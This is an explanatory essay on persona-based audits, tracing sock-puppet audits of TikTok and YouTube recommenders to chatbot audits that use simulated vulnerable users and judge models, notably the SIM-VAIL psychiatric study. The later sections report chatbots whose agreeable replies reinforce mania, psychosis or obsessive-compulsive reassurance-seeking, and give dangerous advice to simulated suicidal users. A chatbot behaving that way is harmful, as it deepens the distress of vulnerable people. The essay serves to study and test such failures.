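# What audits of recommender systems teach independent auditors of chatbots

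## What is a persona-based audit?

In a persona-based audit, an auditor presents an invented user, called a persona, to a computer system and records what the system shows or tells that user. The persona has an age and some interests, and sometimes a history or an illness. For more than a decade, researchers have used this method to audit recommender systems, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. More recently, testers have used it on chatbots, writing to them as a teenager, for example, or as someone in a suicidal crisis.

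### How a feed and a chatbot work

A recommender system learns from what people do. TikTok (2023) says its "For You" feed uses likes, shares, comments and follows, along with video details such as captions and hashtags. Watching a long video to the end counts for a lot, while language and country settings count for less. The system estimates how likely the user is to be interested in each video and ranks the videos by that estimate. A new user who names no interests starts with a general selection of popular videos, and their first likes, comments and replays begin to shape the feed. Some of these signals are explicit, such as a like or a follow, and others are implicit, such as how long someone lingers on a video. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, note that a feed built largely on implicit signals gives people less deliberate control over what they see.

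A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates what is most likely to come next, according to CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*. The model writes its answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the same question can get different answers because several continuations are usually plausible and the model chooses among them partly at random. At each turn, the model's input contains the company's standing instructions, every earlier message and reply, and the user's newest message. The reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn, as Claude Platform Docs' *Context windows* describes for Anthropic's models.

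### From housing tests to algorithm audits

Researchers used made-up people in audits before recommender systems or chatbots existed. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed "audit studies" to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). In a well-known variant, researchers send employers equally good résumés, randomly assigned the name Emily or Lakisha, and compare the responses. Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of internet platforms, but saw one large difference. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines one company, which may well fight back.

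They set out five designs, which later writers still use as the standard list:

- In a **code audit** the researcher obtains the algorithm and reads it. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Reading it may not settle much anyway, because harmful behaviour often appears only when the code meets particular data.
- A **noninvasive user audit** asks ordinary users what they saw, by survey or by having them share their results. It leaves the platform undisturbed, but people misremember, the sample may miss the groups that matter, and without an experiment it is hard to say what caused a difference.
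- In a **scraping audit** a program sends many queries and saves the answers, without pretending to be a person. Journalists at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 Netflix micro-genres like this. The design again involves no random assignment, and it often breaks a platform's terms of service.
- A **sock-puppet audit** uses programs that impersonate users, generally through false accounts. The researcher decides who each user is and can therefore vary one trait at a time. The price is deception, with the legal risk that goes with it.
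- A **crowdsourced audit** replaces the programs with paid or volunteer human testers.

*Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (Krueger, 2022) summarises a later list from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. That list adds audits through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a system.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising and doubted that sock puppets would often be workable, mainly on legal grounds, but sock puppets caught on anyway. *Why do we need to be bots?*, by Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, describes a small German case that shows why. A regional television station had heard from its Facebook followers that they saw only its crime stories. Facebook offered no API for checking this. Asking followers for access to their accounts would have exposed everything else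 in their feeds, because there was no way to isolate the station's news. So the team made 30 fake accounts by hand, all of which Facebook banned within ten days.

### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example that shows each stage. It examines whether TikTok tailors advertising to minors. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but it counts something as an advertisement only if the platform itself is paid to promote it, which excludes an influencer's paid endorsement.

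The team designed pairs of personas. Each pair had a minor aged 16 or 17 and an adult aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness, gaming or politics). The team kept the age gap small so that differences between the two feeds would reflect legal status rather than generational differences in taste.

The auditors **created a TikTok account** for each persona and used it through a desktop browser and a German internet address. The date of birth given at registration was the only sign of age. Because the "minors" did not otherwise behave like minors, the audit measured TikTok's response to a declared age. Creating accounts often takes up much of an audit's budget. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) describes puzzles that block automated sign-up and demands for working phone numbers,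 which lead many auditors of YouTube to skip real accounts and rely on browser cookies.

A new puppet account has no history, so the auditor has to train it. For a day, each of Solarova's accounts searched for terms such as "skincare", while a language model judged from titles and descriptions whether each video fitted the persona. If it did, the account watched to the end, liked the video and bookmarked it. Training stopped after 25 relevant videos or 51 candidates. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) also used 25 videos per topic, but then waited a day for the system to process them. Some auditors check that the training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 puppets as left- or right-leaning users, inspected about 60 recommendations for each, and dropped the accounts that still failed the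 check after retraining.

**The auditor records the outputs.** For ten days in December 2025, the paired accounts ran side by side for an hour a day. They kept engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest, while the software saved the details of every video. Recording can disturb the feed. Kaplan and colleagues intercepted TikTok's network traffic instead of collecting links with the app's "Share" button, because the system might treat a share as a sign of interest.

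Solarova and colleagues discarded politics because both their software and their human checkers struggled to label it, which left 7,095 videos from three pairs. A second model sorted the videos by type of advertising and found advertisements in 1,346 of them. For each persona, the team calculated the share of advertisements that matched its interest, then subtracted the share on the same topic among advertisements shown to personas of the same age with other interests. For example, if 50% of the beauty fan's advertisements concern beauty and 10% of the others' do, the effect is 40 percentage points. The team subtracted the second share because beauty advertising is common on TikTok regardless of who is watching.

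Formal advertisements to minors showed no profiling, as the law requires. Influencer and brand promotion shown to minors was profiled, five to eight times as strongly as formal advertisements to adults. This comparison rests on only six accounts, one for each combination of age and interest.

Other comparisons need different controls. Kaplan and colleagues copied a trained account's viewing history onto several new accounts so they could treat each copy differently and see what one action changed. Chandio and colleagues ran their YouTube crawlers from one location, synchronized to within seconds. They used at least eight identical crawls per test in case YouTube was running its own experiments on some of them.

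### Who counts as a third party

Auditing terms are used inconsistently, especially "external". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who come from inside the organisation, external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third parties. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts anyone with a contract with the audited company as internal and everyone else as external, so a hired firm is external in the first paper but internal in the second. Here, a third-party audit is a test by people who neither built the system nor work for its maker, and a contract to audit counts as working for the maker.

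The DSA's yearly compliance audits fail that test, even though the law calls the auditors independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that under the Commission's original proposal, the platform would choose and pay its own auditor. It also cites a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund, rather than the firm they were inspecting, paid them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry.

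Auditors with no contract are independent of the company, but Birhane and colleagues point out that they struggle to get information and are exposed to retaliation. Often they can only do what any user can, which is to give the system an input and see what comes out. Personas help auditors learn more from that limited access.

### Vulnerable users, and why testers invent them

A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to be harmed by a given reply or recommendation, for example because of age or mental illness. Vulnerability depends on the content, so a teenager might be especially vulnerable to an advertisement but not to a video about cooking. Solarova and colleagues, reviewing research on adolescents, report that minors can often tell that an advertisement is selling something but miss that it is meant to shape their attitudes, and that the parts of the brain needed to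 resist it mature only in the mid-twenties.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) audits chatbots with personas built around depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. Each persona has an aim in the conversation, such as seeking reassurance or asking for help with something risky. Reassurance, though kind to most people, can reinforce the avoidance that keeps obsessive-compulsive disorder going. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses six personas at risk of suicide, from a teenage girl to an elderly person, with troubles drawn from a Singaporean study of suicides. Each persona has two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan.

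Running that experiment on real people would be unethical, because a tester who wanted to learn whether a chatbot would help a suicidal teenager with a method would have to let it try. *DIAL* (2025), a paper on simulating the users of a mental-health chatbot, argues for simulation partly because it spares people poor replies, but adds that simulators should complement human feedback and not fully replace it. Privacy is another reason to use personas. Sandvig and colleagues observed that surveys work badly for subjects people dislike discussing, whereas a researcher can assign a sock puppet an HIV diagnosis or a low income. Personas also make it possible to repeat a test many times. Liao and colleagues kept ten conversations for every combination of persona, stage and chatbot, for a total of 960, more than any patient could sit through.

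### What changes when the target is a chatbot

A feed selects from existing items, mainly based on the user's behaviour. A sock puppet mostly has to watch, skip and like to pass as a user, which is easy to script. The feed's output is a list of videos that another researcher can look up and count, at least for a while.

A chatbot's input is language, so a persona must hold up its side of a conversation. Auditors commonly use a simulated user for this, a language model instructed to write the persona's messages. Within a single conversation, days of training are unnecessary because the persona can disclose its age or despair in the first message. Scoring is harder because each reply is new and has to be judged. Auditors often use a judge model, another language model that scores the target chatbot's replies against a rubric. In the audit by Liao and colleagues, one model played the user, a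 second scored the replies, and people wrote the personas and reviewed the rubric. The team held the conversations through the products' public interfaces because a companion app's design can make it behave differently from the underlying model.

Harm also builds up differently in feeds and conversations. A feed can do harm by repetition, showing someone many videos that would each be harmless alone. In a conversation, each reply answers the last message and then becomes part of the model's input, so a small early misjudgement can affect everything after it. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that tests of single replies miss this, particularly when the chatbot is warm and agreeable and no single message looks wrong. They let conversations run for up to ten turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. Liao and colleagues used 20 turns, after pilots in which most conversations had settled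 into a pattern by about the fifteenth.

Four disputes about feed audits also apply to chatbot audits. The first, over realism, is whether a script that follows recommendations, or a language model playing a depressed teenager, behaves enough like the person it stands for. The second concerns personalisation, meaning any change in output that depends on who the user is or what the user did before. Auditors must work out whether the persona's age or illness caused a change, rather than its other traits, its history or chance. The third is over deception. An auditor who invents people misleads a company and may break its rules or the law, and critics and defenders disagree about when the public interest excuses that. The fourth concerns reproducibility. Companies keep changing their systems, often unannounced, so a second team may be unable to repeat an audit or tell whether its findings still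 hold.

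## Do bots that follow recommendations show what happens to real viewers?

The dispute over realism developed around YouTube. By 2018 and 2019, journalists and politicians were warning that its recommendations gradually led people down a "rabbit hole" toward extreme politics. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* (Whittaker, Looney and colleagues, 2021) reports that YouTube's marketing director had told a British parliamentary committee that about 70% of viewing came from recommendations, so even a slight bias in the system could affect a great deal of viewing. Several teams used bots to test for a bias and found one. Researchers who followed real viewers mostly concluded that the viewers' own tastes mattered more. Since then, the argument has been about whether what happens to bots also happens to real viewers.

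### Where YouTube led the bots

Whittaker and colleagues ran their audit over two weeks in January and February 2019. They opened three YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same 20 channels, ten far-right and ten apolitical. For a week the accounts only loaded the homepage twice a day, to provide a baseline. Then one account watched ten videos per visit, seven from far-right channels and three from apolitical ones. Another reversed those proportions, and the third stayed idle. Two researchers sorted the 1,443 recommended videos by hand, labelling a video "extreme" only if it justified violence or dehumanised a group.

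YouTube was twice as likely to show extreme videos to the account that habitually watched far-right videos, and 1.39 times as likely to show it "fringe" ones, which were radical but did not justify violence. It also placed the extreme videos higher on the page, at a median position of 5 out of 18, compared with 10 for moderate videos. A similar test on Reddit found no such effect, and neither did a rougher one on Gab, a small social network. The YouTube result rests on one account per condition and 85 extreme videos, so some of it could be due to chance. The bot's viewing was also unusually persistent, because when the homepage offered too few far-right videos, it watched the available ones twice to fill its quota.

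*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) describes a far larger audit, which used 100,000 sock puppets. Each puppet was an automated browser that YouTube could recognise only by its cookies. It watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right.

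To place a video on that scale, the team looked at who had tweeted about it and counted the prominent liberal and conservative accounts those people followed. The video's slant is (R − L)/(R + L), where L and R are the numbers of liberal and conservative follows, and it runs from −1 to +1. A video with 10 liberal and 90 conservative follows would score +0.8 and count as "very right", a category that starts at +0.6.

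After this training, the first video on the homepage matched the puppet's category 65.5% of the time for very-right puppets and 58.0% of the time for very-left ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, the match rates were 48.0% and 33.6%. Each puppet then started from a training video and followed YouTube's up-next recommendations for 20 videos. By the end, the share of very-right recommendations to very-right puppets had grown by 37%, while the share of very-left recommendations to very-left puppets had not grown comparably. The videos hardly became more extreme. The average slant moved from +0.77 to +0.79 among very-right videos and from −0.75 to −0.79 among very-left ones.

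The team also checked the recommendations against a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels, with labels such as "Conspiracy", "QAnon" and "Alt-right", but also "Socialist". These channels never supplied more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. Small risks add up over many steps. For example, a 2% risk at each of 20 steps gives about a one-in-three chance of at least one encounter.

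These findings are milder than those the team first announced. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper, said that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but the published abstract reports no meaningful increase in extremity along the trail of recommendations.

Haroon and colleagues defend trained puppets as a middle ground between untrained bots and records of real viewing. An untrained bot gives YouTube no history to personalise from, and auditors cannot use records of real viewing to separate the effect of the recommendations from the viewer's own choices. A trained puppet has a history but makes no choices, so the auditors can attribute to YouTube whatever it is shown as it follows the recommendations.

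Critics object to this absence of choice. Manoel Ribeiro, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, praised the audit's scale but said that the bots had no real histories and that real users "do not blindly follow recommendations as they are shown to them" (Iyer, 2023, *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*). Haroon and colleagues concede in their paper that the audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

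Studies of real viewing suggest that most people do not follow recommendations to extreme channels. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) considered people's channel subscriptions, which earlier work had neglected. They attributed most viewing of extremist channels to a small group of people with high racial and gender resentment, who subscribed to the channels or followed links to their videos. According to Phys.org's 2023 report on the study, 1.7% of viewers accounted for about 80% of this viewing.

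### Bots that copy a real person first

Records of what people watched do not reveal what they would have watched had they left every choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to find out. It had four steps:

1. **Choosing the people.** From a panel that records the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans, the team drew 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 leaned heavily on far-right channels. Such far-right histories made up only about 1% of the pool, so the team deliberately oversampled them.
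2. **Replaying the first half.** Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the person's first 60 videos in order. They watched for half as long as the person had, with a ten-minute cap, and paused between videos in proportion to the person's pauses. YouTube then had the same evidence about all four.
3. **Parting ways.** One bot, the control, went on to the person's next 60 videos. Another always played the top video in the sidebar. The remaining two chose at random, one from the top 30 videos in the sidebar and one from the top 15 on the homepage.
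4. **Measuring the gap.** Every channel had a partisanship score, with left-wing channels below zero and right-wing channels above it. The team subtracted the score of what a rule-following bot watched from the score of what the control watched. A positive gap means that the person's own choices were further to the right than YouTube's suggestions.

The researchers repeated this two or three times for most people, for a total of 1,304 runs.

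On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had copied. The estimated gap in partisanship scores was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video. The scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of 0.08, so the gaps are roughly 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations. These estimates are the constant terms of a regression that also adjusts for the person's history, not plain averages.

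Viewing history mattered a good deal. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap for the top sidebar video by about 0.003, so twenty of them would add 0.06. For centrists, the differences between the control and the other bots were small, under 0.2 standard deviations according to a 2023 preprint of the paper. The gap did not change as the bots followed more recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with a rabbit-hole effect. A separate run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

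The team also tested how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots copied a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the audit by Haroon and colleagues comes from what each team used as its comparison. Suppose that half of what a man watches is far-right and that 30% of YouTube's suggestions to him are. Researchers running a sock-puppet audit would compare his homepage with a centrist's and rightly find it heavily slanted, while researchers using counterfactual bots would compare the suggestions with what he watches anyway and rightly find a moderating effect. Haroon and colleagues' own data fit this reading. When they plotted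 the slant of the first homepage video against the slant of the training videos, the slope was 0.58, where 1 would have meant that the homepage fully matched what the puppet had watched.

The control bot copies a person who had been using YouTube with its suggestions on the screen, and earlier suggestions may have helped form that person's taste. It therefore doesn't show what the person would have watched without recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that viewing reflects both preference and the platform's influence, and that each shapes the other. The gap they measure is between a person choosing videos and the same person only following recommendations, so it doesn't show where the person's taste came from. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* argues more broadly that it is a mistake to blame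 either "the algorithm" or "the users", because many of these effects emerge from the interaction between them.

The experiment also has practical limits. The bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and only on desktop computers. They ran in early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. Whittaker and colleagues collected their data in the first weeks of 2019, so the two teams may have tested rather different systems, and nobody can now rebuild the old one to check.

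Researchers disagree about whether a bot needs an account. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in trials that recommendations tracked a bot's history differently when it was logged out, so they used real accounts throughout. Chandio and colleagues compared the two set-ups and judged cookies a workable substitute. They also found that the video that starts a trail influences recommendations much more than the training videos do. If so, a persona built over dozens of videos may influence recommendations less than the auditor assumes.

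### The amplification paradox

If the recommendations favour extreme videos, why do they not drive people to watch them? Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, call this the amplification paradox and offer a simple explanation. (Ribeiro and West also worked on the counterfactual bots, so the main critics of the bot audits are partly the same people.)

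Suppose that 10 of the 100 videos in a list are extreme. A bot that clicks at random picks an extreme one 10% of the time. A real viewer might be only a tenth as likely to click on any given extreme video as on any other video. For that viewer, the extreme videos have a combined weight of 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the others a combined weight of 90, so the probability of picking an extreme one is 1/91, or about 1.1%. The bot therefore picks extreme videos from the same list about nine times as often as the viewer does.

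Ribeiro and colleagues built this into a simulation with 600 users and 600 items. The items fall into five topics from far left to far right, and 75 of them (12.5%) are far-right. Each user attaches a value to each item. Centrist items appeal to many users, while extreme items appeal to a few at the edges of the political spectrum. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, a standard technique that suggests what similar users have consumed. It finds the ten users whose records most resemble a given user's and scores each item by how many of them consumed it, giving closer matches more weight. It then offers the user 20 items they have not yet seen.

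When simulated users chose at random, they saw more and more of both extremes, wherever they started, as the bot audits had reported. For those who began with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% in 20 steps. The researchers then let users choose in proportion to how much they valued each item, and compared their choices with what the same users would have picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Users never chose extreme items more often with the recommender than without it, and on average they chose them less often. By this measure the recommender "deamplified" extreme content, even though an audit using bots would have found a rabbit hole in the same system.

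The effect depends on an item having a small audience, not on its politics, so it would occur equally with videos about Japanese carpentry. Ribeiro and colleagues call the model something like an "existence proof", because it shows that both sets of findings can be true of one system, but they did not explore many settings. The tastes of the model's users never change, so the model cannot test the original fear that people who keep seeing extreme videos come to like them.

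### How many accounts should a bot follow?

Bots can also differ from people in ways other than how they choose videos. *Auditing the audits* (2024) examines how many accounts a bot follows and how many tweets it reads in one sitting, both of which auditors of Twitter had set more or less arbitrarily. In one earlier audit, the bots followed fewer than 60 accounts, while three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

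The researchers built a simulated Twitter. They trained a model to predict whether a given user would like or retweet a given tweet, using timelines, likes and retweets recorded by a browser add-on that volunteers had installed. For each of 6,363 real French accounts, they produced one feed ranked by predicted engagement and one with the newest tweets first, and checked how the difference between the two depended on the settings.

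An auditor whose bots follow between 10 and 100 accounts would find a median tweet age of 4.78 hours in the ranked feed and 2.76 hours in the chronological one, a gap of about two hours. With realistic numbers of accounts, the chronological median drops to 47 minutes while the ranked median barely changes, so the gap grows to more than three and a half hours. A bot that follows too few accounts therefore understates how much the ranking delays tweets.

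Short sessions cause an error in the opposite direction. If a bot reads only the top 10 tweets, the ranked feed appears to be 40.0% less diverse in its authors than the chronological one. With sessions of realistic length (the median was 30 tweets), the figure is 29.8%. Each setting affects both the age of the tweets and the diversity of their authors, and an auditor who gets both settings wrong cannot assume that the errors will cancel out. These results come from a simulation that treats every session as independent, so the sizes of the errors could well differ on the real Twitter. Still, the errors are easy to correct, and the paper includes the distribution of session lengths for other auditors to use.

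### What a bot can still show

Auditors can fairly reply that a bot records what the system offers to someone who behaves in a particular way, and that the company is responsible for that offer whether or not most people take it up. The behaviour can also be realistic. YouTube usually plays its top recommendation automatically when a video ends, so a viewer who leaves it running behaves much like the bots Haroon and colleagues used.

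In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* used bots in this way on TikTok. It built hundreds of them and programmed each to linger on certain subjects, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). In less than half an hour, a bot that lingered on sadness and depression was receiving "a deluge of depressing content". The experiment shows what TikTok would recommend to people who lingered as that bot did, but not how many depressed people do.

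Auditors still use sock puppets to study what a platform offers its users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how platforms prioritise colonial content, ran them on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and recorded what YouTube showed on the homepage, in search results, in the sidebar and on autoplay. It is useful to know what YouTube offers Kyrgyz speakers even before anyone works out which videos they click.

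An average can also hide the viewers who matter most. Suppose that, in the earlier list where 10 of 100 videos are extreme, each extreme video has ten times the pull of the others for one viewer. This viewer picks an extreme video 100 times out of 190, or about 53% of the time. If one viewer in a hundred is like that and the rest are the reluctant kind, the overall average is about 1.6%. That sounds reassuring, but it describes neither group. The random bot's 10% doesn't either, but it would at least prompt someone to investigate.

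*Auditing the audits* contains a case of this. Averaged over all simulated users, ranking by engagement gave tweets by far-right members of the French parliament 69.6% more appearances than a chronological feed would have. An auditor might conclude that the algorithm favours the right. Split by politics, the users mostly saw more of their own side: those on the far left saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from centrist ones. (They also saw more of some far-right members, apparently because both groups are hostile to elites.)

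This reply has some force against the counterfactual bots, but less than one might expect. The headline of the university announcement, Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, claims much more than an average effect. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues did look at the far-right minority in particular, and found that the recommendations moderated their viewing the most. Their design is much weaker on people whose views are still forming, because a bot that replays a fixed history or follows a fixed rule cannot be persuaded of anything. Haroon and colleagues expect the worst effects among people who are already predisposed, and neither experiment measured what the videos do to such people. Nyhan, who co-wrote the study of real viewers, makes the related point in University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study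 shows* that YouTube may rarely recommend extremist channels to strangers, but it hosts them for free and directs their videos to subscribers.

### What a system will do, and what usually happens

Bots provide good evidence of what a recommender system will do for a certain kind of user. They show what typically happens to real viewers only if they make choices as people do and the auditor knows how many people resemble them. There is much less disagreement about bot audits when these two questions are kept separate.

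The same distinction applies to chatbot audits. In an elicitation test, the tester pushes a chatbot to find out whether it can fail in a certain way. Prevalence is the share of real users or conversations affected by the failure. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 3 of 10 conversations with a suicidal persona, and one in 10,000 real conversations resembles the persona's. The failure would then occur in about 0.003% of all conversations, or 3,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

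The 3 in 10 rate is reason enough for the company to fix something, even though the risk to an ordinary user is tiny. But it would be wrong to report it as the ordinary user's risk. An audit with personas can't measure that one in 10,000 risk, which has to be estimated from records of real use, such as chats that people donate to researchers.

Realism is also harder with a chatbot. A bot that plays whatever video comes next at least resembles a viewer who has left autoplay on, but in a chatbot audit someone has to write every user message. A persona that keeps pressing for a harmful answer may get one that few real users would reach.

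## How well can a simulated user stand in for a vulnerable person?

SIM-VAIL, the psychiatric audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, uses personas that press for harmful answers. The team looked for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which a chatbot's supportive replies reinforce the thinking that makes the user vulnerable, as reassurance can in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The researchers also asked doctors how realistic the personas sounded, so the audit is useful for examining what a simulated user can and cannot stand in for.

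### How SIM-VAIL works and what it found

The team built 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, from depression to insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from the conversation. Some users want a belief confirmed, permission for a risky step, or reassurance that lets them avoid something. Others lean on the chatbot as their main companion, play down their symptoms, or treat them as admirable. The simulator played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations. The chatbots came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, and the newest dated from September 2025.

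In every conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, the target chatbot answered, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the finished conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 scales, 13 of them about mental health. Sonnet also scored each exchange separately. The main measure is "concerning behaviour", on which 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

Three psychiatrists wrote the instructions for the simulated user. In the profile that pairs mania with risky action, for example, the user is excited about a sudden career change or a large bet and invites the chatbot to support the plan. The user must never state its aim or ask for a method of self-harm, so the chatbot can't fail just by answering an openly forbidden request.

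Scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Among the target models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with an average of 1.02, GPT-5 was second with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. But Sonnet 4.5 had also played the user, and another Claude model was the judge. When the team reran the audit of Sonnet with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Sonnet's average rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two figures come from different judges.

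Scores also rose as conversations went on, fastest for mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some deteriorated gradually, some became worrying almost at once, and some got worse and then recovered. To find out what drove the rise, the researchers found the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation. They replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer one in the same voice and had the chatbot answer again, and the new reply scored clearly lower. In a separate experiment, they kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, which lowered the chatbot's scores over the next five turns by about 0.4 points.

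Auditors should be cautious because rewriting a single user message can greatly change the chatbot's reply, so their findings depend heavily on whether real people write such messages.

As a control, the simulator also played a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, and these 162 conversations scored significantly lower. The team concludes that the risks are specific to vulnerable users. But the instructions also kept the healthy user's problems small, and these milder topics could account for some of the difference. For example, the depressed persona considers giving up on work, relationships and self-care, while the healthy one thinks of quitting a job or puts off a difficult email.

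To check the judge model, the team recruited 27 doctors in Britain and the United States, who made 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings of concern correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Doctors who rated the same exchange agreed slightly less, at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but the doctors often disagreed about what was harmful. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist who had helped write the profiles, scored 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely.

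The authors work at University College London, Oxford, Sydney, the UK AI Security Institute and Microsoft. Matthew Nour, who supervised the project, is a Microsoft employee, Weilnhammer is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, and Microsoft paid for the doctors' ratings. None of the nine chatbots tested is Microsoft's, but Microsoft's Copilot competes with them. A UK government research fund paid for the simulations. The team has published the transcripts and code, so outsiders can check the work.

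### A plausible message and a typical patient

The doctors also rated the realism of the simulated messages, giving them an average of 4.15 out of 5. They thought 44% of the messages read as genuine, 36% were broadly plausible and 1% were clearly artificial. However, they were asked whether they could imagine a real person saying this to a chatbot, and they knew that a language model had written the user's side. They also saw one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation developed as a real one would.

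A rating like this also cannot detect a lack of variety. A die that always lands on four gives a believable result on every throw, and only a record of many throws reveals the problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues do not claim to have a comparable record for their simulated users, which they describe as approximations, "not empirically calibrated digital twins" of patients.

It is also unclear what clinicians should compare the simulated messages with. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that clinicians may be most familiar with therapy sessions, whereas people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Basing personas on real cases helps, but the messages may still not read like those of real users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) drew its 30 personas from 40 documented cases, and clinically trained raters confirmed that the simulator expressed distress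 and delusion as intended. The paper still describes the messages as "stylised relative to organic chat logs".

*The Average Patient* (2026) measures the missing variety directly by having 17 language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients and comparing their answers with those of real respondents. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Two people with the same total can have very different symptoms. For example, one person might have only the first six symptoms and another only the last six, all nearly every day. Both score 18, and the differences between their answers to each question also add up to 18. Two simulated patients who answer 2 to every question score 18 each too, but the difference between them is 0.

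Among respondents with the same total, real people differed from one another in their answers, on average, 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated ones, depending on the model and questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, the models reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts at least 99% of the time, far more often than real respondents with the same totals. They also overstated severity. Models playing someone "mildly" depressed gave a median total of 12, although the mild range ends at 9.

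People are better than language models at pretending to be injured. In an earlier experiment, researchers told uninjured students to fake an injury for money. Those students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. Language models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often.

The paper explains the sameness with a limit from information theory:

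H(X) ≤ I(P; X) + Σ H(Xₖ | P)

Here H(X) is the total variety in the patients' answers, I(P; X) is how much of the persona's information reaches the answers, and the last term adds up the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. A persona that names one of four severities carries at most two bits of information. Each answer also varies little once the persona is fixed, so the simulated patients cluster around an average. Adding a biography hardly helped, though a longer persona could in principle, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words worked much better, restoring half to two-thirds of the variation in simulated interviews.

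A chatbot auditor learns much less from ten runs of one persona than from ten patients. A chatbot might respond well to someone who is sleepless, hopeless and exhausted at once, yet miss a person who sleeps soundly and mentions only feeling worthless. The personas in *The Average Patient* were mostly less detailed than SIM-VAIL's, and its interviews followed a fixed script, so the shortfall could be smaller or larger in a free conversation.

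### What the search for failures does to the rates

SIM-VAIL's simulated user had to stay in character while planning messages likely to make the chatbot fail. It could end the conversation once it judged that it had found a failure, and conversations could last at most ten turns.

Small risks add up over the turns of a conversation, as they did along the YouTube puppets' trails. If each of a chatbot's replies had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, about 65% of ten-turn conversations would include at least one harmful reply, so an audit should report the number of turns along with the failure rate.

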